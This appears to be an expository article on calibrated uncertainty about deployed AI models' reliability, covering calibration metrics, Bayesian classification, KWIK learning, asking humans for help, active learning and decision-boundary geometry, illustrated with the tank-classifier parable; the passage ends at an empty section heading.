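# Calibrated uncertainty about when deployed AI models will behave reliably

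## What would it mean to be calibrated about an AI model's behaviour?

Developers test an AI model on some inputs, and other people then use it on different ones. Calibrated uncertainty about the model's behaviour means giving each new input a probability that the model will behave as it should, with those probabilities matching how often it does. If they match, the model behaves as it should on about 90% of the inputs given a probability of 90%. The idea is older than modern machine learning, and weather forecasters did much to develop it. Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them as data arrive, is one systematic way to produce such probabilities. How well it works depends on the data, the initial hypotheses, and how the new inputs relate to the old ones.

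Good test results may not show that a model will behave reliably after deployment. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with a parable in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a survey of research problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the parable, the US army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They went back to the photographs and found that the network was sorting them by brightness, because every Soviet tank was in sunshine and every American tank was under cloud.

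The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, finds that they contradict one another, and concludes that the story probably began with a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Taylor and colleagues also relay an account from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. His laboratory made microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and its classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

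If a training set contains only Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud, two rules fit it perfectly: "Soviet means this shape of tank" and "Soviet means bright". The rules agree on a new picture of a Soviet tank in sunshine, so it doesn't matter there which is right. They disagree on an American tank in sunshine. Taylor and colleagues use the term "inductive ambiguity identification" for the problem of building systems that detect when the training data leave the right answer badly under-determined, and then ask a person. The system should ask only when necessary, because if it asked about every photograph, a person would still have to classify them all.

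### Two questions, one kind of event

Someone buying the tank classifier might want to know how often it will be wrong over a year of use, while a soldier holding one photograph wants to know whether it is wrong about that photograph. Suppose that one photograph in ten shows a tank in the "wrong" weather, and that the network errs on exactly those. Its failure rate is 10%, but the risk of error on each photograph is close to either zero or 100%, depending on the weather. The soldier's question is harder to answer, and it requires different tools from those used to estimate failure rates.

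Both questions need a yes-or-no event. We write Y = 1 if the model's output on an input meets a stated requirement and Y = 0 if it does not. This is easy when the output is a label. When the requirement is that a reply be harmless, someone has to write down what counts as harmless (say, "the reply contains no instructions that would help to build a weapon"), and someone or something has to judge each reply against that definition. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do this for AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using a simulated customer-service benchmark called τ-bench. One event is whether the agent completed the task. Another is whether it followed a set of rules, such as verifying a customer's identity and charging the right amount. To judge rule-following, a language model reads the transcript and lists violations, and an empty list counts as compliance.

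The event can also cover a long stretch of behaviour. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) gives a whole episode of dozens of actions a single label, based on whether the agent solved the task. The target at every step is the probability of eventual success given the history so far. Hathidara labels episodes rather than steps because many routes lead to the goal, so it is often unclear whether a given step was correct.

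Mistakes in the labels distort any measure of calibration. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Earlier reviewers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues found that the agents' measured calibration was noticeably better on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set.

### Measuring calibration

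Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, explains calibration with a weather forecaster. Take all the days on which the forecaster put the chance of rain close to 30%. If it rained on about 30% of them, and the same agreement holds at every other level, the forecaster is well calibrated. For a model's behaviour the condition reads

P(Y = 1 | stated probability is π) = π, for every value of π in use.

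Rudner and Toner (2024) give a medical example in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. If a system is calibrated, eight in ten of the retina scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease should come from diseased eyes. This condition applies to the average over all inputs that received the same number, so it doesn't constrain any single input. Most misunderstandings about calibration come from missing this point.

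A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. Forecasts rarely repeat exactly, so analysts group them into bins, often ten of equal width. Perfectly calibrated forecasts fall on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, because successes came less often than forecast, and points above it indicate underconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked several language models, before they took any action, for the probability that they would solve a task in a computer terminal. All were overconfident on average, by amounts ranging from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 on the easier of two benchmarks to 41 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the harder one.

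Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average absolute gap between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases.

The Brier score averages (c − Y)² over all cases without binning them, where c is the stated probability of success and Y is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the model succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. If the true chance of success is p, the expected score for stating c is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The second term is zero only when c = p, so forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. The first term comes from the randomness of the outcome and doesn't depend on c.

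All of these measures are estimated from a finite number of cases. LeDuc (2026), in *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets*, simulated a spring whose stiffness the forecasting method got moderately wrong, then counted how often a statistical test found strong evidence of miscalibration. The test found it in 9% of trials with 20 cases, 64% with 200, and 98% with 2,000. A reliability diagram from a few dozen test cases can therefore look fine even when the forecasts are miscalibrated.

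### Ninety per cent, every time

Suppose a model succeeds in 90 of 100 uses. A constant forecaster that gives each use a 90% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, because the stated probability matches the observed frequency. But its forecasts don't help anyone decide which uses to check for the ten failures, because every use has the same probability.

A sorting forecaster notices that 80 of the uses are of a familiar kind and gives those a 97.5% chance of success and the other 20 a 60% chance. If 78 of the 80 and 12 of the 20 succeed, these forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, and a person who checks only the 20 doubtful cases catches eight of the ten failures. A gloomy forecaster divides the uses the same way but gives the familiar ones a 60% chance and the others 20%.

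| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% on all 100 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| Sorting | 97.5% on 80, 60% on 20 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.83 |
| Gloomy | 60% on the same 80, 20% on the same 20 | 0.38 | 0.212 | 0.83 |

The last column shows AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so the gloomy forecaster scores as well as the sorting one.

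The Brier score depends on both properties. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into the variance of the outcomes (0.09 here for any forecaster), plus calibration error, minus resolution, which is higher when forecasts separate groups with different success rates. Resolution is zero for the constant forecaster and 0.0225 for the sorting forecaster. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies this split to people judging images of cells, and *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies it to language models rating their own answers.

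ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* argues that calibration is useful for estimating averages. If the forecasts are calibrated on the new inputs, their mean predicts the success rate there before anyone has graded an output. The constant forecaster is good enough for this. Decisions about individual cases need discrimination, which recalibration cannot supply. Rescaling the gloomy forecaster's numbers can make them less pessimistic, but Rabanser (2025) stresses in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that an adjustment that preserves the order of the scores cannot correct a wrong order.

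Near-constant forecasters occur in practice. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, meant to detect a rare kind of conflict in the model's stored knowledge of facts that change over time. Their ECE was below 0.02, which looks very good. But their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66, so they had learned how rare the conflict was but not much about where it occurs.

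*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) trained better predictors, separate "assessor" models that predict whether a language model will answer a given question correctly. On questions like those in training, the best-performing type was almost perfectly calibrated and reached an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, the most predictable of the models it covered. For factual questions, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, find that published AUROC values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining doubtful questions, it must also withhold 52% of its correct answers. That loss is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

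Progress on the two properties has also been uneven. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in the recent ones. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. Hathidara trained an agent to forecast its own success. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. An AUROC pooled across all tasks mixes these two abilities, so a high score can overstate the second.

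Averages can hide a worse problem than a lack of discrimination, because a forecast can be right overall but wrong for every group. Suppose that the 80 familiar uses are in English and the other 20 are in a language the model handles badly. The constant forecaster's 90% is right over the hundred, but it is 7.5 points too low for the English speakers and 30 points too high for everyone else. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) scores success predictions one language at a time for this reason. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) centres on the stricter standard of calibration within groups, under which about 90% of the members of each group given a 90% forecast should turn out well.

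One could keep dividing the groups until each holds a single input, which would answer the soldier's question. This is impossible for weather, because nobody can replay a day to see how often it rains. An AI model can be run repeatedly on the same input, and Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. But repeated runs only measure how much the model's output varies on that input, and someone still has to grade the answers. A network that relies on brightness will get the sunny American tank wrong all five times.

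### Where the probabilities come from

Bayes' rule starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, set before seeing the data. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the products to add up to one. The results are the posterior probabilities.

In the tank example, suppose there are two hypotheses, "type" and "brightness", each with a prior probability of one half. Both assume that the labeller makes a mistake 5% of the time. The training photographs are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the posterior stays at one half each, however many photographs there are. Suppose the next photograph shows an American tank in sunshine. The label "American" has a probability of 95% under the type hypothesis and 5% under the brightness hypothesis. Averaging these by their posterior weights gives a posterior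 predictive probability of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, which expresses the ambiguity as a number that a system can act on.

If a person now labels the picture "American", the probability of the type hypothesis rises to 95%, and the prediction for the next sunny American tank becomes 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. The label reduced epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about which hypothesis is right and can be removed with more data. Further labels would move the prediction towards 95%, but no higher. The remaining 5% is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the labeller's random slips and would persist even if everyone knew the right rule. We can't tell from the prediction alone which kind of uncertainty it reflects, since a fair coin also gets 50%, and more tosses wouldn't improve that prediction.

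The result is sensitive to the prior, because when the data cannot separate two hypotheses, the confidence comes entirely from the prior. Learning methods tend to find simple rules first, and brightness is simpler than tank type, which could justify a higher prior on brightness. With a 90% prior on brightness, the same calculation gives the sunny American tank a 14% probability for the label "American" and 86% for "Soviet", with no more evidence than before.

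The problem is worse if the right hypothesis is missing. A model class is well-specified if it contains the process that generated the data, and misspecified if not. A class that contains only brightness rules will assign 95% to "Soviet" with no indication that the rule might be wrong. Taylor and colleagues write that Bayesian classifiers in general can detect an ambiguity if they have the right variables, but that having them is "quite difficult in practice".

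In theory, Bayesian predictions are calibrated when the statistical model is correctly specified. The documentation of Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, shows that if the true value is drawn from the prior and the data come from the model, 90% posterior intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Dawid shows that, under mild conditions, a forecaster becomes calibrated in the long run if their prior covers a class of processes that includes the true one.

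Dawid also shows how a misspecified statistical model can pass the ordinary calibration test. Suppose a forecaster assumes that every use of an AI model succeeds independently with the same unknown probability, and starts by treating all values of that probability as equally likely. After r successes in n uses, the posterior predictive probability that the next use succeeds is (r + 1)/(n + 2), so 90 successes in 100 uses give 91/102, or about 89%. If failures actually come in runs, perhaps because of a faulty tool, the forecasts still match the overall frequency in the long run and pass the test, but they are too high for uses that follow a failure.

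That forecaster assumed that the cases were independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), like photographs picked at random from one archive, with each put back before the next pick. Exchangeability requires only that reordering the cases leaves their joint probability unchanged. Cards from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first draw makes another ace less likely. Taylor and colleagues consider exchangeability only slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption. Both conditions fail if the Soviets start disguising their tanks once they learn of the classifier.

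The difference between exchangeability and independence can still matter for calibration. Suppose a hidden flaw is equally likely to be present or absent, and the model succeeds 10% of the time with it and 90% without. Before any results are in, every use has a 50% chance of success, and the uses are exchangeable. A forecaster who never learns the results will keep forecasting 50%, but the observed success rate will be near 10% or near 90%. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) proved more generally, in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, that a coherent Bayesian, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, always expects to be calibrated if they learn the outcomes of earlier cases before each new forecast. Without that feedback, they expect to be calibrated on exchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent.

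Dawid found the first half of this result disturbing. A coherent forecaster who learns the outcomes must assign probability one to being calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. The probability a Bayesian system assigns to being calibrated is therefore no evidence that it is, and checking requires comparing its forecasts with outcomes.

### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a wrong action costs $500 and asking a person, who always knows the answer, costs $20. If the probability of success is p, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × $500. This exceeds $20 when p is below 96%, so asking is cheaper below that threshold. Rabanser's thesis gives the classical form of this rule, which C. K. Chow introduced in 1957. It assigns a loss of 1 to an error, a fixed loss to abstaining and no loss to a correct answer. The system should then abstain when the probability of error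 is greater than the loss from abstaining.

With a 96% threshold, the constant forecaster's 90% is always too low for the system to act, so it asks in all hundred cases and spends $2,000. Acting every time without asking would cost $5,000 for ten failures. With the sorting forecaster, the system acts on the 80 familiar cases and asks about the other 20, spending $1,000 on two failures and $400 on questions, or $1,400 in all. The gloomy forecaster's numbers are all below 96%, so the system again asks every time. But if graded examples are available, an engineer can see that the right cut-off for those numbers lies between 20% and 60%, which also brings the cost down to $1,400. Discrimination therefore makes the saving possible, and calibration lets the engineer set the threshold from the costs alone, without graded examples.

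The rule treats each question as if its answer helped only with the case at hand. That is true when the doubt is aleatoric, but an answer that reduces epistemic doubt also helps with later cases. One label raised confidence about the next sunny American tank from 50% to 90.5%.

The rule also demands very high confidence as the stakes rise. If an error costs $100,000 and a question still costs $20, the system should act without asking only when its probability of being right is above 99.98%. At that level one case in 5,000 fails, so confirming that the stated probabilities are right would take tens of thousands of graded cases. Taylor and colleagues are concerned with errors of this kind, so they consider a guarantee of being right 95% of the time insufficient. They look instead to methods that answer "I don't know" whenever the hypotheses that still fit the data disagree.

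## How does Bayesian classification express doubt about a new input?

The tank example had only two possible rules, but most classifiers choose from a continuous range. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, adds up weighted features of the input and turns the sum into a probability. Ordinary logistic regression keeps only the best-fitting weights, while the Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and averages their predictions. Plausible weights give similar answers on familiar inputs but can give very different ones on unfamiliar inputs. When the answers differ this much, the average moves towards 50%.

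### From weights to a probability

Let x be the list of an input's features, w a list of weights of the same length, and y the label, which is 1 or 0. The label can be a class such as "Soviet", or it can be the event that some other AI model behaves as required on x. Statisticians call the weighted sum a = w·x the logit. The sigmoid function σ turns it into a probability:

P(y = 1 | x, w) = σ(a), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)).

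A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of 4 means 98%.

The calculation starts with a prior over the weights. A common choice gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², which makes very large weights improbable. The likelihood of w is the product of the probabilities that w assigns to the observed labels of all the training examples. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior.

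The rescaling step of Bayes' rule needs an integral that has no exact formula here, so the Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian. We first find its peak ŵ, the single most probable set of weights. This amounts to ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which engineers call weight decay. We then measure how sharply the logarithm of the posterior curves at the peak:

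A = I/τ² + Σ σ(aᵢ)(1 − σ(aᵢ)) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over the training examples, and each logit aᵢ is computed at ŵ. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance A⁻¹. Each example narrows it, but only along the direction of that example's features. The variance stays at τ² in any direction orthogonal to every example's features.

For a new input x, the logit therefore has a Gaussian distribution with mean m = ŵ·x and variance s² = xᵀA⁻¹x. The prediction is the average of σ(a) over that distribution, which again has no exact formula. In 1992 MacKay, in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, proposed a simple approximation:

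p ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πs²/8) ).

One way to derive the formula is to replace the sigmoid with the cumulative Gaussian Φ(λa), which has nearly the same shape and, if λ² = π/8, the same slope at zero. The average of Φ(λa) over a Gaussian with mean m and variance s² is exactly Φ(λm/√(1 + λ²s²)). Switching back to the sigmoid gives the formula.

For an input with m = 4 and s² = 0, the weights leave no doubt about the logit, and p = 0.98. If s² = 25 instead, the square root is 3.29, the logit shrinks from 4 to 1.22, and p is about 0.77. Numerical integration gives 0.774, so the approximation is good here. MacKay called this shrinking "moderation" and found that it improved performance. He also used the Bayesian framework to set the strength of weight decay, by comparing how probable the training data are under different values.

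Moderation never moves a prediction across 50%, so the more probable label stays the same, but it can change how inputs rank by predicted probability. An input with m = 2 and s² = 0 gets 88%, while one with m = 4 and s² = 25 gets 77% despite its higher logit. Averaging over weights can therefore improve discrimination as well as calibration, which recalibration that preserves order cannot do.

### The tanks again, with a weight for brightness

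Suppose each photograph has two features. The shape of the tank is +1 for Soviet and −1 for American. The light is +3 for sunshine and −3 for cloud, with larger numbers because brightness is more conspicuous. Let y = 1 mean "Soviet", set τ² = 4, and train on 100 photographs of Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud.

Every training photograph has the features (1, 3) or (−1, −3), so the data constrain only the combination w₁ + 3w₂. The posterior peaks at w₁ = 0.64 and w₂ = 1.93. For another sunny Soviet tank, the logit has mean m = 6.4 and variance s² = 5.4. For a sunny American tank, with features (−1, 3), the mean is nearly as high at 5.1, but the variance is 17.9 because the logit is −w₁ + 3w₂, which the training data only partly constrain. The table shows the probability of "Soviet" for each photograph.

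| Classifier | Sunny Soviet tank | Sunny American tank |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and light, best weights only | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Shape and light, averaged (Laplace and MacKay) | 97% | 86% |
| Shape and light, averaged by numerical integration | 99.8% | 92% |
| Light only, averaged (Laplace and MacKay) | 98% | 98% |

The best weights alone give almost the same result for the two photographs. Under the 96% threshold from the earlier cost example, a system using them would act on both and misclassify the American tank. A system using either kind of average would act on the Soviet tank and ask about the American one. The Laplace figures are too low for both photographs because a symmetric Gaussian centred on the peak misses the true posterior's long tail towards large weights.

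The last row has no weight for shape, so the two photographs are identical inputs and get the same answer. Taylor and colleagues make this point with a variable L for how much light levels matter to the classification. A classifier that is uncertain about L becomes uncertain about exactly the pictures whose label depends on L. A classifier that used only shape would also be confident, and correct, about the sunny American tank, but the training data would not justify its confidence.

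Even with both weights, the average favours the wrong answer because of the scale of the features. If the light were ±1, like the shape, the problem would be symmetric and the prediction for the sunny American tank would be exactly 50%. Tripling the scale makes a weight on light affect the prediction as much as a weight three times as large on shape, which has the same effect as a prior in favour of brightness.

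Bayesian classification also takes a lot of computation, because the matrix A has one row and one column per weight. For a network with a million weights, A has a trillion entries. Approximations can avoid storing the full matrix, but they have no general guarantee of accuracy. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) calls Bayesian learning a best-effort method whose reliability is only empirical.

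### Two kinds of 50%

Entropy can show whether a prediction near 50% comes from epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 at 50% and 0 at certainty. If hypothesis h predicts p_h, and p̄ is the average prediction weighted by the posterior, then

H(p̄) = average of H(p_h) + mutual information.

The average of H(p_h) is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which hypothesis was right, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information between the label and the hypothesis measures epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all the hypotheses make the same prediction, whatever that prediction is.

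The table applies the split to the two rules from the earlier example, "type" and "brightness", each with a 5% rate of labelling mistakes. The last row adds two hypotheses that both predict 50%, as they might for a photograph too blurred to show anything.

| Case | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny Soviet tank, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Sunny American tank, equal weights | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
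| Sunny American tank, 90% on brightness | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Blurred photograph, both rules at 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Mutual information also measures how much we should expect to learn from one label about which hypothesis is right. For the sunny American tank with equal weights, either label moves the posterior from 50–50 to 95–5. The entropy of the posterior falls from 1 bit to 0.29, a gain of 0.71 bits, which matches the table. We would learn nothing about the two rules from a label for the blurred photograph.

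For logistic regression, computing the same split requires sampling. One draws many sets of weights from the posterior, computes each set's prediction for x, and averages the predictions and, separately, their entropies.

In the row with 90% on brightness, the rules conflict as sharply as before, but the mutual information has fallen by more than half because one rule now has little weight. This is a weakness of the measure, because the low value is misleading if that weight comes from a poor prior.

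### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

If one mistake would be a catastrophe, a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 10% should be able to block an answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out a framework for learning in this way, called KWIK. The learner has a class of hypotheses that contains the right one. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For each input, the learner either answers, or outputs "I don't know" and then sees the label. A run fails if any answer is wrong by more than a tolerance ε. The learner must keep the probability of a failed run below δ and the number of "I don't know" outputs below a fixed bound.

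For a finite class H with noiseless labels, a simple algorithm achieves this. It keeps a set V of hypotheses, initially all of H. If every hypothesis in V gives the same output for a new input, the algorithm returns that output. Otherwise, it requests the label and removes from V every hypothesis that got it wrong.

The right hypothesis never gets a label wrong, so it always stays in V. When all the hypotheses in V agree, their answer is correct, so the algorithm makes no mistakes. When they disagree, the algorithm asks for the label. At most one of their outputs matches it, so at least one hypothesis leaves V. V starts with |H| members and always keeps at least one, so the algorithm asks at most |H| − 1 questions.

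With the two tank rules, that means only one question ever, if the labeller makes no mistakes. The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the inputs, so the guarantee holds even if the photographs in use differ from those in training, or if the enemy picks them after studying the classifier. The guarantee does require the right hypothesis to be in the class.

Li and colleagues give an example in which the bound is useful. A bar has n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict from the list of customers present whether a fight will break out. With 20 customers there are about a million possible groups, but only 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 379 questions.

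The bound is much less useful when there are many hypotheses and each differs from the others on only a few inputs. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) analyses the case where exactly one input is positive. If an AI model misbehaves on a single combination of 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 candidates, and any new input might be the bad one until the learner has seen it. In the worst case, the learner asks 1,048,575 times, which costs about $21 million at the earlier price of $20 a question. A learner that always predicts good behaviour makes only one mistake, so asking is worthwhile only if that mistake would cost more than that.

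Allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Sayedi and colleagues show that with one permitted mistake, a learner needs only about √(2|H|) questions for any finite class H. For a million hypotheses, this is about 1,400 questions, compared with 999,999 when no mistakes are allowed. Their algorithm predicts with the majority of the remaining hypotheses when the minority is small, and asks when it is large. If the majority is wrong, only the small minority remains, and the learner then asks whenever those hypotheses disagree. The method assumes that the learner sees the right answer after every prediction, so that it can detect its mistake.

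### Noise, linear classes and networks

Noisy labels make the elimination step unsafe, because a single wrong label can eliminate the right hypothesis. The learner then has to estimate probabilities from repeated observations. Li and colleagues need (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses to estimate a single coin's chance of heads to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a tolerance of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 tosses. With several competing hypotheses, their algorithm adds up each one's squared errors over the inputs where the hypotheses conflict, and discards a hypothesis only when its total is clearly worse. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes the resulting test, under which an input is ambiguous if models that have done well so far disagree about its probability by more than ε.

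KWIK learning also works for some infinite classes. If the output is a linear function of d features and there is no noise, d questions are enough. Suppose the input (1, 1, 1) has the value 3 and (1, 0, 0) has the value 1. Subtracting the second from the first shows that (0, 1, 1) has the value 2. The value of (0, 0, 1) is still unknown, because no linear combination of the known inputs produces it. The learner asks only about inputs that it can't build from known ones, and there can be at most d of these. With noise, the best bound that Li and colleagues report grows as d³/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors, so having ten times as many features raises it about a thousandfold.

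In the same example from Li and colleagues, a learner that fits one set of weights can go wrong permanently. It has to choose between routes through a network of roads with unknown costs. An ordinary regression on the first trip's data estimates that the best route costs 14, when it really costs 12. The learner keeps taking a route that costs 13, so it never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

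These results apply to functions with numerical outputs. Linear classifiers are harder because they output only which side of a boundary an input falls on. Even with one feature and one unknown threshold, an adversary can always choose the next input from the gap between the highest input known to be negative and the lowest known to be positive, so the learner must request the label every time.

The eluder dimension makes this precise. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs such that, for each input, some hypothesis matches the truth on all the earlier inputs but differs from it on this one. A learner that answers only when all the surviving hypotheses agree must ask at every step of such a sequence, so for noiseless yes-or-no labels the eluder dimension is the worst-case number of questions. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* that it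 is infinite for linear classifiers. For linear functions with numerical outputs, it is about d log(R/ε), where R limits the size of the weights.

They also prove a lower bound for a single unit that outputs max(0, w·x + b), a common building block of neural networks. Its eluder dimension is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2). With d = 20 inputs, R = 1 and ε = 0.025, the bound is ten billion. Such a unit can output zero everywhere except on one small patch of the input space. The patch could be in any of at least ten billion separate places, and finding zero at one of them doesn't help predict the output at the next.

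A large network contains many such units and can often fit its training data along with either label for a new image. A KWIK learner that kept every network consistent with the data would therefore request a label for nearly every new image. Taylor and colleagues expect that extending KWIK to neural networks would require different statistical assumptions for this reason.

In the threshold example, assuming that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution greatly reduces how often the learner has to ask. It has to ask about the nth input only if that input is the closest to the threshold on its side among the first n. At most two of the first n inputs are the closest on their side, and all n are equally likely to have come last, so the chance of a question is at most 2/n. Over a million inputs, the expected number of questions is below 30.

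*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes a weaker assumption than independence. An adversary may choose the distribution of each input, but may not concentrate it too heavily on any small region. The paper also assumes that an action a mentor approves in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. For many classes, including linear classifiers, the rate at which the learner asks for help then falls to zero, as does the total extra risk of catastrophe compared with leaving every decision to the mentor. This guarantee is weaker than KWIK's zero errors, since the mentor may be fallible and the result holds only in the limit of long runs. The paper also proves that, without some such restriction on the mentor's policy or the inputs, a learner that asks at a vanishing rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

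A system without a mentor is worse off. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can only act or abstain, where acting can do unlimited harm. If every input is far from its earlier experience, the learner has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial.

### Choosing what to label

A KWIK learner takes inputs as they come, whereas an active learner chooses which inputs people label, usually to reach good accuracy with few labels. In the tank case, the active learner could search unlabelled photographs for an American tank in sunshine, and a single label would rule out brightness before anyone used the classifier.

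Query by committee, which Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, draws several hypotheses at random from those that fit the data and requests a label where they disagree. This takes far less computation than checking every hypothesis. Choosing the input with the highest mutual information also looks for disagreement, but takes the strength of each prediction into account. Choosing by total entropy would waste labels on inputs that are ambiguous under every hypothesis, such as blurred photographs.

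*Reliable prediction* points out that a learner free to choose its questions may pick strange ones whose answers are of little use. One remedy is to draw candidate questions from a realistic model of what people ask. A KWIK learner avoids the problem because it asks only about inputs that have arrived.

A committee that chooses training data well can still be a poor safeguard after deployment. Suppose the brightness rule has a posterior probability of 90% and the tank-type rule 10%, and a sunny American tank appears. Two randomly drawn members disagree about it only 18% of the time. Even a committee of 20 is unanimous in 12% of draws, almost always for the wrong answer. Missing the disagreement matters little during training, because another photograph like it will probably turn up, but after deployment it is an error. A KWIK learner that still held both rules would have asked for the label.

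## What does the geometry of the decision boundary add?

Each hypothesis a classifier might adopt divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each answer. The decision boundary is the surface where these regions meet. A small change to an input near the boundary can change the answer, so distance from the boundary captures some kinds of doubt about an answer well, though it misses others completely.

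### Distances and logits

In logistic regression with an added constant b, the boundary is the set of inputs where the logit w·x + b is zero. The vector w is perpendicular to it: any two boundary points x₁ and x₂ both have a logit of zero, so w·(x₁ − x₂) = 0. The shortest route from an input to the boundary therefore runs parallel to w. On the positive side, a step of length t in the direction −w/‖w‖ lowers the logit by t‖w‖, so the logit reaches zero when t = (w·x + b)/‖w‖. Covering both sides,

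distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The two-feature tank classifier's best weights were 0.64 for shape and 1.93 for light, which gives ‖w‖ = 2.03, and its bias b was 0. A sunny Soviet tank has a logit of 6.4 and lies 3.2 units from the boundary. The sunny American tank, which the classifier gets wrong, has a logit of 5.1 and lies 2.5 units away.

We have to divide a logit by ‖w‖ to get a distance to the boundary in units of the input, because the logit also depends on the scale of the weights. If we double both weights, every logit doubles and every prediction becomes more confident, but the boundary stays where it was.

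A deep network has one logit fᵢ for each class, and the boundary between classes i and j is where fᵢ and fⱼ are equal and higher than the rest. This surface is usually curved, and there is no exact formula for the distance to it. Dividing the gap fᵢ − fⱼ by the length of its gradient gives a rough estimate, which is exact only if the gap keeps the same slope all the way to the boundary. Alternatively, an adversarial attack searches for the smallest change to the input that switches the answer. The size of the change it finds is an upper bound on the distance, because the search may have missed a smaller one.

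*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) works out a case where distance does determine the probability. Suppose two classes are equally common and each forms a round Gaussian cloud with variance v, with the centres D apart. The correct probability of the first class is then σ(αr), where r is the signed distance from the boundary and α = D/v. With D = 2 and v = 1, an input one unit from the boundary, on the first class's side, has an 88% probability of belonging to that class. With v = 4, the clouds overlap more, and the same distance gives 62%.

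Even in this simple case, the logit depends on the loss used to train the network. Panahi and colleagues show that the usual cross-entropy loss gives the logit αr, which grows in proportion to distance. Training on squared error with targets of +1 and −1 gives a logit that levels off at 1. Both losses produce the same boundary, but with α = 2, inputs at distances 1 and 5 get logits of 2 and 10 under cross-entropy and 0.76 and 0.9999 under squared error.

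### Far away from the data

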